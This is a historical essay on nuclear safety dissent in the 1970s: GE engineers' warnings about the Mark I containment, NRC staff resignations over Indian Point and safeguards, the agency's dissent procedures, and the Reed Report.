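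Gail Ross, who led the company's delegation, said that the critics' exhaustive efforts had not produced "a single new issue" and that General Electric had no material disagreement with the NRC staff's replies to the engineers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1976) similarly told a New York congressman in a letter on 31 March that it had met the three men and concluded that it was already giving their concerns "adequate consideration".

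These replies answered Anders's first question, whether the engineers had raised anything the advisory committee didn't know about. But a regulator can know about a defect for years before anybody repairs it. The harder question came from the Joint Committee, which asked Dade Moeller, the advisory committee's chairman, whether there was a limit to the unresolved problems a plant could have and still be allowed to run. Moeller replied in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that the type of problem mattered, not the number. Moeller thought further study would show that many had no safety significance. The containment problem was more serious.

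### How the Mark I containment works

General Electric's reactors boil water in the core and send the steam to a turbine. If a large pipe breaks, the steam escapes into the containment. A conventional "dry" containment is big and strong enough to hold all of it. General Electric's first standard design, the Mark I, uses a smaller vessel rated for lower pressure and keeps the pressure down by turning the steam back into water.

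The reactor stands in the drywell, a steel vessel shaped like a light bulb. The torus, a doughnut-shaped chamber partly filled with water, encircles the lower part of the drywell. Eight to ten large vents run from the drywell to the torus and feed between 48 and 120 pipes, each about two feet across, with their open ends three or four feet under water. If a pipe breaks in the drywell, the pressure drives air and steam through the vents and into the water, where the steam condenses and the pressure falls. The emergency cooling system also draws on this water, so a ruptured torus could both release radioactivity and deprive the core of cooling water.

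The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation Report* (1980) traces the containment design to tests done between 1958 and 1962 for two Californian projects, Humboldt Bay and Bodega Bay. The tests simulated pipe breaks up to about twice the size of the worst one assumed in the design, and measured the pressures the containment would have to hold. The designers then allowed for pressure, heat, earthquakes and the weight of the water, but not for the force of the water being thrown about.

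General Electric discovered this force between 1972 and 1974, while testing a later containment, the Mark III, with better instruments. When the pipe breaks, the drywell is full of air or nitrogen, which reaches the pool before most of the steam.

1. The gas pushes the standing water out of the pipes and forms a large bubble at their ends. The pressure of the bubble forces the torus downwards.
2. The bubble expands and lifts a solid slug of water, which slams into the pipework above. The rising water also compresses the air at the top of the torus and so pushes the torus upwards.
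3. The slug breaks up into froth and falls back. All this takes three to five seconds.
4. Steam follows and condenses unevenly, so that the pressure in the pool oscillates. As the flow weakens, water surges back into the pipes at irregular intervals, which engineers call chugging.

Tests abroad had revealed the oscillations in the last step. Operating plants provided further evidence, because the torus also shook when their relief valves discharged steam into the pool during ordinary disturbances. Engineers had designed the torus mainly to hold pressure, but it would also have to withstand a series of sudden forces, first in one direction and then in the other.

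### What the engineers said about it, and what the utilities changed

Others had discovered this problem, and the NRC was pursuing it before the engineers resigned. In February 1975 the agency wrote to every utility with a Mark I about the relief valves, and in April it wrote again about pipe breaks, asking the owners to work out the loads and their effect. The owners formed a group and made General Electric its technical leader. Bridenbaugh headed an industry review of the containments. The three men said their concern began in July 1975 and arose from how the company and sixteen utilities were handling the matter.

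They disagreed about what to do in the meantime. By February 1976 only one plant, in Vermont, had shut down over the containment, and the NRC had said in January that the others did not have the problem because their construction was different. "That is not true," Bridenbaugh told the committee, and said that other plants might have similar hazards. Engineers checked this claim over the next six years.

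The NRC divided the work in two. In a short-term study that ended in December 1977, its staff checked whether each containment could bear twice the most probable loads from a major pipe break before it failed. They concluded that it could, and that the plants could keep running. But the plants lacked the safety margin that NRC regulations required, so the agency exempted them from that requirement for about two years. In a longer programme, the NRC then set out to restore the original margin, using deliberately pessimistic loads.

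By 1980 the United States had 25 Mark I reactors in operation or under construction. The long-term programme produced four general remedies for them:

- keeping the drywell at a slightly higher pressure than the torus, so that less water stands in the pipes
- shortening the part of each pipe that is under water
- fitting deflectors to shield the pipework from the rising slug
- putting perforated ends on the relief-valve pipes, which greatly reduced the force of their discharges

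Each utility was to choose its own combination of these and structural reinforcement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared the issue resolved in August 1982, according to its *Mark I Long Term Program*.

Bridenbaugh was therefore right that the trouble went well beyond Vermont, and the NRC's assurance of January 1976 was wrong or at least much too broad. The exemptions also partly support the charge that plants fell short of federal standards. The NRC's studies do not support closing the plants, although the NRC justified letting them run with a test against probable loads, which was less strict than the test the design was supposed to pass.

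It is unclear how much the resignations contributed to the repairs. The NRC sent its letters at least ten months before the testimony, so some kind of programme was already under way. The Reed Report, a confidential General Electric study that came up at the same hearings, had also dealt with these loads. But the engineers did tell Congress, in public, that the regulator's reassurance about the other plants was false.

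### Earlier doubts in the AEC's files

Stephen Hanauer, who had led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, knew of other weaknesses in these containments. *Bypass Effects in GE Pressure Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1971) described how steam might get from the drywell to the air space of the torus without passing through the water. The most likely route was through twelve relief valves in the torus. These valves let air flow back to prevent a vacuum, but one that sticks open also lets steam flow the wrong way.

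This would not matter much after a large break, but after a small one, uncondensed steam would slowly raise the pressure on both sides. Engineers expected a large break to begin as a small leak. If the leak then widened, the main rush of steam would add to this pressure and could burst the containment. General Electric argued that this required two separate failures and was too improbable to worry about. The AEC's staff disagreed, because a valve that nobody could easily inspect might jam at any time in forty years, and "half the accident" would then already have happened. An operator could turn on water sprays to lower the pressure, but these would ruin equipment and perhaps the reactor. Hanauer did not think it fair to expect somebody on the night shift to make that choice.

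The staff also had limited means of checking the company's calculations. A week after Hanauer circulated the review, they asked Milton Shaw's division for better methods. They explained in the request, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Containment Response Analytical Model Development* (1971), that for these containments they could independently analyse only the peak pressure.

About 40 containments of this general type already had approval. General Electric asked the staff and the advisory committee "not to mention" the problem publicly, for fear of delaying hearings in progress. The staff decided that it would have to "'fess up" in its safety evaluations, and expected trouble at the Vermont Yankee and Pilgrim hearings. Then the advisory committee issued a letter on another plant, Hatch 2 in Georgia, without mentioning the problem. Hanauer noted that this gave the staff "a little more time".

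An answer in the public file on Hatch 2 discussed the subject, so it was not quite concealed. But the Union of Concerned Scientists was contesting Pilgrim and would have had little reason to read the file of a reactor in Georgia. An insider could have told the group where to look.

In September 1972 Hanauer went further. *Pressure-Suppression Containments* (Hanauer, 1972) proposed that the AEC discourage all designs that rely on condensing steam, including Westinghouse's, which used ice, and stop accepting them for new construction permits after about two years. The staff had recently reexamined General Electric's ten-year-old tests and decided that both the staff and the company had always misread them, by using data from tests that did not apply to accident conditions. At the Quad Cities 2 plant in Illinois, five of the troublesome valves had stuck partly open, and the new indicators had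 failed to show it. Any hydrogen from an accident would also be more concentrated in a smaller containment. Hanauer even doubted that the design was much cheaper once all the costs were counted.

Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague, replied five days later. Hendrie (1972) called the idea attractive in some ways, because dry containments were simple and had no bypass problem. But everyone in the field, including the regulatory staff and the advisory committee, had accepted the newer designs. Hendrie wrote that reversing that policy now "could well be the end of nuclear power", would raise doubts about plants already licensed, and would "generally create more turmoil than I can stand thinking about".

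By 1978 the exchange was in dispute in Congress, and Hendrie was at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* responded to Hanauer's technical points. In 1980 Hendrie complained to Senator Gary Hart that critics were reading internal notes from those years in the worst possible light, and that the notes left out the background and sometimes attempted "wry humor". That is a fair warning about leaked or released memos in general, and the line about turmoil does sound like a tired joke. But in his 1972 reply, Hendrie rejected the proposal because of what it would do to the industry, without disputing any of Hanauer's technical objections.

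The memos support the engineers only indirectly. Hanauer worried about steam bypass, valves and hydrogen, and neither memo mentions water striking the torus. He also wanted to stop future designs but did not ask the AEC to close operating plants.

### Why Fukushima is only partial support

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where the older reactors had Mark I containments. Three cores melted, and their containments failed to hold in the radioactivity. The New York Times soon reported on the 1972 memos, and the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that 23 American reactors still had the same type of containment. Bridenbaugh, who had worked on the Fukushima plant for General Electric, helped explain the accident to the press.

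Fukushima confirmed that a Mark I containment could fail in a severe accident, but the accident differed from the one Bridenbaugh had warned Congress about. The loads at issue in 1976 occur in the seconds and minutes after a large pipe breaks. At Fukushima, the operators could not remove heat from the reactors for hours or days, and the temperature and pressure inside the containments rose too high. A torus strengthened against pipe-break loads would not necessarily survive those conditions. A larger dry containment would probably have taken longer to fill, but without cooling it might also have failed eventually.

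Hanauer's memo fits the events at Fukushima somewhat better, because it listed hydrogen and the containment's small volume as weaknesses. But he was thinking of hydrogen exploding inside the containment. Operators prevent this in the Mark I by filling the containment with nitrogen. At Fukushima the hydrogen leaked out and exploded in the surrounding buildings.

### MHB Technical Associates

After the ballot campaign, the three men set up a consulting firm in San Jose, MHB Technical Associates, named after their initials. It advised state agencies in California, New York, Illinois and four other states, and public bodies in Sweden and Norway. It wrote a study of the risks of the Barsebäck reactors for the Swedish government and contributed to the Union of Concerned Scientists' critique of the NRC's main study of accident risks. Its members also testified at NRC hearings and before state utility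 commissions.

This was a new kind of help for intervenors. Ford and Kendall had taught themselves reactor engineering from laboratory reports and then looked for specialists who would talk. A state could now hire people who had spent their careers in the industry to read the applicant's safety analysis, advise the state's lawyers and testify. In May 1981, Hubbard sat through every session of the hearing on low-power testing at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, as a consultant to Governor Edmund Brown Jr.'s lawyers. A consultant in the room can tell a lawyer which answers to pursue while the witness is still on the stand.

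The affidavit Bridenbaugh and Hubbard swore that August is a good example of their evidence. The applicant, Pacific Gas and Electric, wanted permission to load fuel into its first reactor and test it at up to 5 per cent of full power. The affidavit addressed how long the loading and testing would take, and what difficulties they would cause if the NRC later required changes to the plant.

Bridenbaugh and Hubbard estimated that the whole programme would take about 60 days, and 90 at most. They allowed up to 30 days for loading the fuel, though this had taken less than a week at Salem 2, a similar plant in New Jersey. The tests would take less than another 30 days, and perhaps only 18. The plant manager had told Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, in Hubbard's presence, that the company's own schedule was 58 days. Bridenbaugh and Hubbard presumably wanted to show that the tests could be over before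 the NRC had finished its reviews. By then radioactivity would have spread through the cooling system, making any alteration slower, harder and more expensive.

The estimate was less certain than the agreement with the plant manager suggests. The affidavit cited three other reactors that had recently gone through the same steps, and by its dates North Anna 2 took about 80 days, Salem 2 about 133 and Sequoyah 1 about 140. Bridenbaugh and Hubbard attributed the delays at Salem and Sequoyah to specific causes, such as 60 days of inspecting and repairing pipe supports at Sequoyah, and expected Diablo Canyon to avoid them. That may have been reasonable, and they gave the NRC the dates to judge for itself.

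Another passage in the affidavit is weaker because it compares the amount of radioactive iodine in the core with the amount that would escape in an accident. The engineers said that the core would contain 4.5 million curies after low-power testing, whereas the company's analysis of a major accident at full power assumed that only 192 curies would escape in the first two hours. The contrast looks far more alarming than it is. The core would contain about twenty times as much iodine at full power, so if the same small fraction escaped at 5 per cent power, the release would be around ten curies. The company's assumption might have been too optimistic, but the affidavit did not show that it was.

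For all of this, the two men relied on the applicant's safety report, testimony, the trade press and the records of other plants. Diablo Canyon's reactors were a Westinghouse design, and none of the evidence came from General Electric secrets. The men were useful because they knew how plants start up and what the documents left out. They could use that knowledge in case after case, unlike a leaked memorandum, but it would gradually go out of date.

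### Whether committed witnesses can be trusted

General Electric's supporters had an obvious objection to the three men. The engineers had timed their resignations to influence a vote, with help from a fellow member of a movement that wanted to change the world. They later earned their living as consultants to clients who were often in dispute with the industry, which gave them a reason to find problems. The iodine comparison is the kind of thing one would expect from a witness arguing for one side.

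The objection also applies to the witnesses on the other side. The managers who told the advisory committee that cracked parts did not matter worked for the company that had sold the parts. General Electric pointed to hundreds of people in the industry who believed that reactors could be safe, but people who lost that belief were more likely to leave, and those who stayed had salaries to protect. Minor had given up a well-paid job after sixteen years, which is decent evidence that he was sincere. Sincere people can still be mistaken, though, and a group whose members have persuaded one another may be especially prone to error.

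Commitment probably does the most harm to how witnesses choose and emphasize facts, and to judgments that nobody can readily check. It matters less when the other side has the same documents and can answer. General Electric corrected the engineers on the dropped control rod within weeks. It could not refute their containment claim in the same way, because the loads were real and the original design had not allowed for them. Nobody put their claim that reactors threatened all life on Earth to a comparable test, and their work at General Electric gave them no special knowledge of that question.

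Their opponents soon came to take them more seriously as witnesses. In 1976 the NRC said that it was already giving their concerns adequate consideration, but it later hired Bridenbaugh as a consultant to its programme for making reactors safer.

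## NRC staff who resigned or dissented

Robert Pollard, who testified to Congress in February 1976 along with the three General Electric engineers, was an electrical engineer at the NRC. He coordinated the staff's licensing review of Indian Point 3, a Westinghouse reactor about 24 miles north of New York City. NRC staff knew how the agency had come to accept a problem, which of their colleagues had objected, and how much of this the agency had told the public. They rarely had new evidence that a part cracked or a test had gone badly, as a vendor's engineer might, because they got most of their design data from the companies they regulated.

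Outsiders who obtain the internal files can often check such evidence by comparing them with the NRC's published safety reports. However, a regulator may have a good reason for accepting a departure from its rules but explain it badly, in which case the dissenter has exposed a poor report and not necessarily a dangerous plant.

### Pollard's resignation

Pollard handed in his resignation on 13 January 1976. A few minutes later the NRC's chairman, William Anders, heard about it from Mike Wallace of CBS, who was interviewing him on camera. Wallace then described Pollard's concerns, including specific ones about Indian Point, so Pollard had evidently briefed CBS beforehand.

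Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that Pollard called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, which had built them, replied that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. This was a weak answer because Pollard was worried about Units 2 and 3, and the twelve years seem to have been those of Unit 1. The AEC licensed Unit 1 in 1962, and it had stood idle since October 1974, when its temporary exemption from the emergency cooling rules ran out.

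The NRC announced two inquiries a week after Pollard resigned. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Investigates Employee's Allegations* (1976) named Benard Rusche, the director of reactor regulation, to examine the safety issues, and Thomas McTiernan, the agency's inspector, to examine how managers treated their staff's views. Rusche ran the office that had reviewed Indian Point, so the first inquiry was hardly independent. The agency was still asking Pollard for specifics when it said that other staff had "thoroughly examined" every issue he had raised so far and had resolved them all during the licensing review.

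### Containment isolation at Indian Point 3

Pollard's *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (6 February 1976) gives four specific examples, and the one about containment isolation is the easiest to check.

Many pipes pass through the wall of a containment building. After an accident, the plant must close the ones it doesn't need, or radioactive material could escape through them. Two of the NRC's General Design Criteria, its minimum requirements for reactor designs, set out four acceptable valve arrangements for these pipes, each using valves that were locked shut, valves that closed automatically, or both. An applicant could use another arrangement only for "a specific class of lines", such as those serving instruments, and only after showing that it was acceptable on "some other defined basis".

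At Indian Point 3, two signals would close the automatic valves in an accident. The first, sent when emergency cooling started, would close most of them. The second, sent when the containment sprays started, would close the valves on pipes that carried cooling and sealing water to the main pumps. According to Pollard, many of the plant's pipes matched none of the four arrangements. Some had valves that neither signal would close, and Consolidated Edison wanted permission to leave these open while the reactor was running. The company considered it adequate to have an operator close them after an accident.

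If one of these pipes is open when the reactor loses its coolant, it stays open until an operator, who is busy with the accident, remembers to close it. This may be acceptable if the pipe belongs to a closed system that would hold the radioactivity in, or if the operator has plenty of time. Demonstrating that requires identifying the pipe, describing the closed system and stating how much time there is. Pollard could find no such analysis, and neither the staff nor the company had named a class of pipes that qualified for different treatment.

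He asked the staff's containment specialists why they had accepted the design. They told him that they knew it did not meet the criteria, that it was no different from those of other licensed plants, and that it was too late to require changes. None of these answers is a reason to think the valves were safe. The second would be some evidence of safety if the staff had properly analysed the same arrangement at an earlier plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Safety Evaluation of the Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 3* (1973) states that it will identify the other plant wherever it relies on an earlier evaluation, but the part on containment isolation identifies none.

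That part of the report describes the double barriers and the two automatic signals. It then says the staff reviewed the valves against the criteria and concluded "that the design meets the intent of these criteria", but it does not mention the non-automatic valves. Pollard wrote that such selective reporting "subverted" the rest of the licensing process, because the public and the licensing board would judge the plant only on the favourable facts.

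Pollard's account is incomplete too, because it omits a disclosure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a month before he resigned. In *Supplement No. 2 to the Safety Evaluation Report* (1975), the staff reported that the company wanted to leave certain non-automatic valves open, continuously or intermittently, while the reactor was running. The staff had obtained a list of the valves, the company's reasons and its procedures for closing them, and found their earlier conclusion "unchanged". From December 1975, a careful reader could therefore learn that the valves existed, but not which ones they were or why the staff trusted an operator to close them.

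A finding that a design meets the "intent" of a rule can be legitimate. In the same supplement, the staff accepted the company's method of testing the containment's air locks for leaks after each opening, because it put the space between the door seals under more pressure than an accident would. They rejected the method for the six-monthly tests because it did not cover the whole surface of the lock. The NRC also granted the company a formal exemption from another leak test and explained why. The staff could therefore justify a departure from the rules in a few sentences, but they did not do so for the isolation valves.

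### Submerged valves, flywheels and cables

Pollard's second example had been discovered more recently. After a pipe break, water from the reactor and the emergency systems collects at the bottom of the containment, where it might cover and disable many electrically driven valves, including some meant for use in an accident. The company proposed to raise a few of the motors above the expected water level and do without the others. Consolidated Edison was already writing to the NRC about the details for Unit 3 four days before Pollard resigned.

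Pollard asked whether the platforms for the raised motors would survive an earthquake, and whether the plant might need one of the flooded valves if an accident took an unexpected course. He also doubted that anyone had analysed the new procedures as thoroughly as the original design. This example is hard to reconcile with the NRC's statement that it had already resolved everything, because in the December supplement the staff wrote that they were still reviewing the company's proposal. (Pollard may not have mentioned the valves by 20 January, in which case the statement was true but not very informative.)

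The staff had a sensible reason to wait at Unit 3, because the licence they were considering covered only loading fuel and testing it without starting a chain reaction, and fresh fuel needs no emergency cooling. But Unit 2 was already operating, and the latest correspondence Pollard knew of suggested that nothing would change there before a refuelling shutdown planned for April. He called this "totally irresponsible" and argued that the NRC let plants run until somebody could prove that they should stop, instead of requiring sound technical evidence that they were safe.

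This was the main disagreement between Pollard and the agency. The NRC often reasoned that an accident was unlikely during the time it would take to fix a problem. In the December supplement, for example, the staff accepted up to a year of operation while Westinghouse corrected deficiencies in its tests of how electrical equipment would withstand an accident. Some reasoning of this kind is unavoidable, because few plants would run if the NRC closed them over every open question. But it becomes less convincing as open questions accumulate, because an accident could then escalate in more ways.

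The third example concerned the pumps that circulate the reactor's water, each of which has a heavy flywheel. If a pipe breaks, the escaping water may drive the pump like a turbine, spinning the flywheel so fast that it bursts. The fragments would carry a lot of energy, and their paths are hard to predict. Pollard called the problem unresolved and cited fourteen documents that discussed it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards put flywheel fragments on the agenda of the same working group that heard General Electric's answers in March 1976.

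The last example was about cables and other electrical equipment. The NRC expected a plant's safety systems to keep working after any single failure, so designers installed duplicates. Engineers keep duplicates apart so that one fire can't destroy them all. But Unit 2 had a single tunnel for its electrical cables, and its emergency diesel generators stood together in a sheet-metal building. The company had built a concrete wall to protect the diesels' control panel, but no similar barrier between the diesels.

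Unit 3 had two cable tunnels, but Pollard did not think this was much better. The plant had three sets of emergency equipment and needed two of them after an accident. At least two sets had to share a tunnel, so a fire there could leave only one set working.

Pollard drew on the agency's own files for this example. In April 1970 the staff described Unit 2's electrical weaknesses to a subcommittee of the advisory committee. The subcommittee was "appalled", according to a staff record of the meeting. By the time the staff prepared their report to the full committee, they had "accepted" or "resolved" some of these items, "approved with some reluctance" others, and left the rest open. Pollard inferred from two reports marked "Official Use Only" that the staff had let many items pass because so much else was deficient that upgrading a few would do little good. An outsider could have learned from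 the plant's drawings that the cables shared a tunnel, but would have needed the files to learn how the agency's experts had reacted.

### What the NRC found and what changed

The NRC set up a special task group to review the technical subjects Pollard had raised, and senior managers then reviewed the group's work. In the same March 1976 letter that answered the General Electric engineers, the NRC wrote that the group had found "adequate consideration" of every subject, and that none of them was new. Pollard had complained that the staff already knew about the problems and had accepted them without giving proper reasons, so the finding answered only part of his complaint.

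The agency's meaning of a "resolved" issue was also unclear. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explained in April 1976 that its own reports on problems common to many reactors sometimes used the word "in an administrative sense", before anyone had finished the technical evaluation or put the solution into practice. The NRC's staff may have used it more strictly, but the public could not have known.

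In a separate review, the New York State Energy Office (1977) concluded that the NRC had adequately evaluated all but two of the issues before Pollard resigned. The two exceptions are more persuasive because the office consulted Consolidated Edison, the NRC and the electricity industry's research institute, while its letter to the NRC mentions no discussion with Pollard.

One exception was tornado damage at Unit 2. The NRC had put the probability of the most severe tornado it considered in reactor design at 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or one in fifty million. But many of the buildings were not designed to resist tornadoes, and a much weaker one might wreck them. The NRC had not given the relevant number, the probability of any tornado strong enough to do serious damage.

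The other exception was containment isolation. Units 2 and 3 each had two auxiliary steam pipes with only one isolation valve per pipe. The state's engineers thought these pipes did not meet the criteria, even as the NRC had interpreted them for the plant's other pipes. The engineers disagreed with most of Pollard's charges but found him partly right on this issue, which he had documented best.

Indian Point changed over the next few years, according to a February 1980 Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision on a petition from the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose staff Pollard had joined by 1978. After comparing the two reactors, the company made seven changes at Unit 2, which the agency described in September 1976. These included adding a second, independent switch and a second pressure sensor to the safety circuits. The company also moved or modified the valves and electrical equipment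 that would have been under water. After a fire protection review, it agreed to put shields between the diesel generators, as Pollard had wanted, but did not expect to finish them until the end of 1980.

The NRC attributed these changes to its own reviews and gave Pollard no credit. Work on the valves had certainly begun before he resigned. His publicity may have sped up some of the changes, but it is hard to say which.

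The NRC refused the petition's request to suspend both reactors, but it ordered their owners to identify the significant differences between the two within 90 days and either justify or correct them. Pollard had similarly urged the NRC in 1976 to examine Unit 2 for the faults he had found at Unit 3. In 1980, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky cited a staff estimate that Indian Point and the Zion plant north of Chicago accounted for about 40 per cent of the accident risk from all American nuclear power. That figure probably reflected the number of people living nearby more than the defects on Pollard's list.

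### Ronald Fluegge and the other engineers

Ronald Fluegge, a 28-year-old NRC engineer, resigned in autumn 1976 and told the New York Times that the agency was issuing safety reports "carefully censored to conceal major safety problems". He also said dozens of large plants were running in populated areas despite known deficiencies. Fifth Estate's *Nuclear Plants* (1976), an article in a radical Detroit newspaper, quotes the interview and adds that nine other staff engineers had accused the NRC of refusing to act on safety questions they had raised.

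Fluegge applied Pollard's complaint to the whole industry. The Indian Point report gives it some support, since the staff left out a departure from the rules even though their specialists knew about it. But the report alone cannot establish that the information was "censored," which implies that somebody removed it on purpose.

The NRC answered the engineers in a 300-page study. *Fifth Estate* complained that nothing of consequence had come of it, but the newspaper was writing within weeks of the resignation, too early to tell. That December, Rusche and the new chairman, Marcus Rowden, testified at a Senate Committee on Government Operations hearing on the agency's safety and licensing procedures. Similar complaints from ten engineers are stronger evidence that the agency handled dissent badly than a complaint from one, but they add little evidence about any particular defect, which has to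 be judged on the engineering.

### James Conran and the safeguards memorandum

James Conran, another NRC staff member, was worried about safeguards, meaning the guards, searches and bookkeeping that stop people from stealing plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb. In an open letter to the NRC, he alleged that "deliberately misleading information" about safeguards had gone to Congress, intervenors, the public and even the agency's own safeguards staff.

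The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, supported Conran before a House subcommittee in July 1977. Its witnesses were Thomas Cochran and Arthur Tamplin, the Livermore critic of the AEC's radiation limits. In *Mr. Conran's Allegations*, Cochran and Tamplin (1977) said that the group had obtained two internal NRC documents in January 1976. They did not name the source, so there is no good reason to assume it was Conran.

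The more important document was a memorandum by Carl Builder, director of the NRC's safeguards division. Builder wrote that he was "not in a position to judge current safeguards" as adequate or inadequate. He feared that some or even many facilities could not stop the smallest threat the agency was considering, one dishonest employee or three outside attackers. The second document, a draft summary of a security study, suggested that a real attack would probably involve six to eight people.

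The group petitioned the NRC for emergency measures on 2 February 1976, the day the General Electric engineers resigned. It had Builder's memorandum, so it could compare the agency's private doubts with its public replies.

| Date | What the NRC or its officials said |
|---|---|
| 19 January 1976 (internal) | Builder could not judge whether safeguards were adequate |
| 11 February 1976 | All the facilities named in the petition complied with the regulations |
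| 22 March 1976 | Their safeguards were adequate to give reasonable assurance of public health and safety |
| 20 July 1976 | All 15 facilities reviewed had weaknesses, and seven could not be relied on to defeat the smallest threat |
| Autumn 1976 | After improvements, every facility visited could meet that threat, though the inspectors were less sure of several |
| 21 January 1977 | Emergency action would be a "drastic procedure", and the NRC denied the petition |

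Cochran and Tamplin called these replies a cover-up. The February statement may well have been true, because the regulations did not specify how large an attack a facility had to withstand, and a company could comply and still be unable to stop three armed people. The March statement is harder to defend, because it went beyond compliance and called the safeguards adequate two months after the responsible official had said he could not tell whether they were.

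An NRC task force investigated Conran's allegations and agreed with some of them. Officials had been assuring people that no bomb material was missing or stolen. The task force found that the methods of accounting for the material were too uncertain to "permit absolute statements" of that kind, although it had no evidence that the uncertainty put the public at undue risk. Cochran and Tamplin slightly overstated the report when they said the task force had admitted that the NRC misled their group about how hard it is to build a simple bomb. The passage they quoted only calls certain answers "the most questionable".

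Conran also suspected that government officials might have been involved in stealing nuclear material. He was concerned about a fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, where AEC investigators in the 1960s could not account for about 94 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The task force did not ask to see the secret information on the case and said it did not know whether anyone had diverted the uranium. Conran argued for official involvement because it would fit the facts he had observed. That is weak evidence, since carelessness and poor bookkeeping might fit them as well.

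### How the NRC made dissent official

The NRC introduced its first rules on dissent soon after the resignations. On 10 February 1976, four days after Pollard's report, Anders announced an "open door" policy, under which any employee could take a professional disagreement to any manager or commissioner without fear of reprisal. Rowden repeated the promise on 2 November, soon after Fluegge left. The next day Rusche's office issued a written procedure. An engineer who disagreed with a staff position could raise the matter with successive levels of management and then describe it in a memorandum to the division director. The director would consult Rusche, make the final decision and explain it in writing.

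This was an improvement because it produced a record, but the managers responsible for the reviews still made the decisions. In December, six days before the Senate hearing, the NRC's executive director, Lee Gossick, set out a similar procedure for the whole agency.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Survey of Policies and Procedures* (1978) compared its procedures for handling dissent with those of other organisations, such as the State Department, where staff could send dissenting views straight to the Secretary of State. Pollard was among those consulted. The survey defined a differing professional opinion as an employee's professional view that departs from the organisation's policy or a proposed staff position on a matter that might affect public health or safety. It found no indication that the NRC's procedures could deal with such opinions effectively. None of the agency's three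 channels (line management, the open door and the advisory committee) provided for checking later whether a dissenter had suffered retaliation.

A dissenter faced another obstacle when a case was before a licensing board. The NRC barred private communications about pending cases, so an employee could not simply walk through a commissioner's open door to discuss one. The employee could go to the advisory committee or put the opinion on the formal record of the case. (In May 1978 the NRC also adopted a policy on telling boards about important new information.)

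Two proposals would have helped intervenors directly. The advisory committee recommended that every safety report list the issues on which staff had major reservations, along with the opposing arguments and the reasons for the final decision. Joseph Hendrie, by then chairman, told senior staff in September 1977 that a written dissent attached to a proposed position would appear in the safety report and the public file. If this had been the practice in 1975, Pollard could have attached his objections to the Indian Point supplement, and anyone contesting the plant could have read them without waiting for him to resign.

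The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* describes two formal programmes that the NRC later established for staff dissent. An employee assigned to review a draft document can refuse to approve it and file a non-concurrence, which the agency must answer in writing. Employees can use the differing professional opinion programme if they object to a decision outside that review or are dissatisfied with the response to a non-concurrence.

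The NRC's inspector general asked staff about these programmes in 2009 and 2012, and 2,981 people answered the second survey. By then 91 per cent had heard of them. About 15 per cent said they would not use the differing professional opinion programme, and 18 per cent thought that using it would harm their careers. Only a slight majority believed it was effective. These answers are well over a decade old, and they measure trust in the programme, not how often a dissent changed a decision.

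In the same survey, 61 per cent agreed that staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. Dave Lochbaum, who wrote the article, concluded that the other 39 per cent believed they could not. That probably overstates the problem, because some of them may have been unsure, as many were on other questions. His comparison with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is more telling. After workers found serious damage to its reactor vessel in 2002, the NRC kept the plant shut until 2004, partly because its owner had not done enough to improve the safety culture. In a survey of the plant's workers, 70 per cent felt free to raise concerns with management, and the NRC treated such results as a reason to keep the reactor closed. By comparison, 69 per cent of the NRC's staff were willing to use the agency's dissent programmes. The questions were not identical, so the match is only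 rough.

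## How a confidential General Electric report reached a licensing hearing

The Reed Report, the General Electric study that came up at the 1976 congressional hearings, was insider evidence from people who had no quarrel with the company. Reginald Jones, General Electric's chairman, ordered it in the autumn of 1974 and put a senior vice president, Charles Reed, in charge. Jones wanted to know how the company could make its boiling water reactors more competitive by keeping them running more of the time. Reed's group wrote the report for top management and did not expect outsiders to read it.

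### A study of why reactors stood idle

General Electric (1978) described the study to a licensing board. Reed's task force consisted of nine experienced scientists and engineers, seven of them from outside the nuclear division. They met eleven times, for two or three days each time, while ten smaller groups studied subjects such as fuel, materials and quality control. The main report, dated 1 July 1975, had about 140 pages and a 21-page summary. The task force also used ten subtask reports, totaling another 713 pages, but did not endorse them.

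Reed told Congress that large nuclear plants on one utility's system were available about 72 per cent of the time, and that raising this to 85 per cent would be extremely valuable. The company's turbine generators were available 98.5 per cent of the time. The task force wrote that its work "was not a safety review" and that it had found no reason to believe the plants broke safety requirements.

Reactors often lose output for safety-related reasons. Operators have to cut power when a calculated margin is too small, and shut down to repair a cracked pipe, so a frank inquiry into lost output was bound to cover a good deal of safety. NRC staff summarised the report's findings in a 1987 re-evaluation, NUREG-1285. The group on nuclear systems had traced several of the expected power cuts to a marketing strategy that committed General Electric to ever larger designs before tests and experience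 had verified them. Internal audits had found engineers who did not know their manuals and, in some instances, had not followed approved procedures. Intervenors had complained for years about the unverified larger designs, but had no vendor document to support them.

When the task force had finished, General Electric's licensing staff searched the report for defects the company was legally required to disclose to the NRC. They identified 27 safety-related items, later merged into 25, and concluded that the company had nothing to report because the NRC already knew of each one. The company acknowledged in a 1978 footnote that the list did not necessarily include everything in the report that might relate to safety. The NRC, Congress and the Black Fox licensing board still came to rely on it.

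### How the NRC came to read it

The NRC's chairman and one other commissioner first heard of the study on 21 August 1975, in a casual conversation with General Electric officials at San Francisco airport. Nobody from the agency read it until 23 and 24 February 1976, when two NRC officials, Donald Knuth and Warren Minners, went through it at the company's Washington office. By then Bridenbaugh, Hubbard and Minor had raised it before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and Hubbard had urged that the NRC see the findings. Knuth and Minners did not take a copy, which the NRC's general counsel had agreed was unnecessary given the risk of leaks from any government agency.

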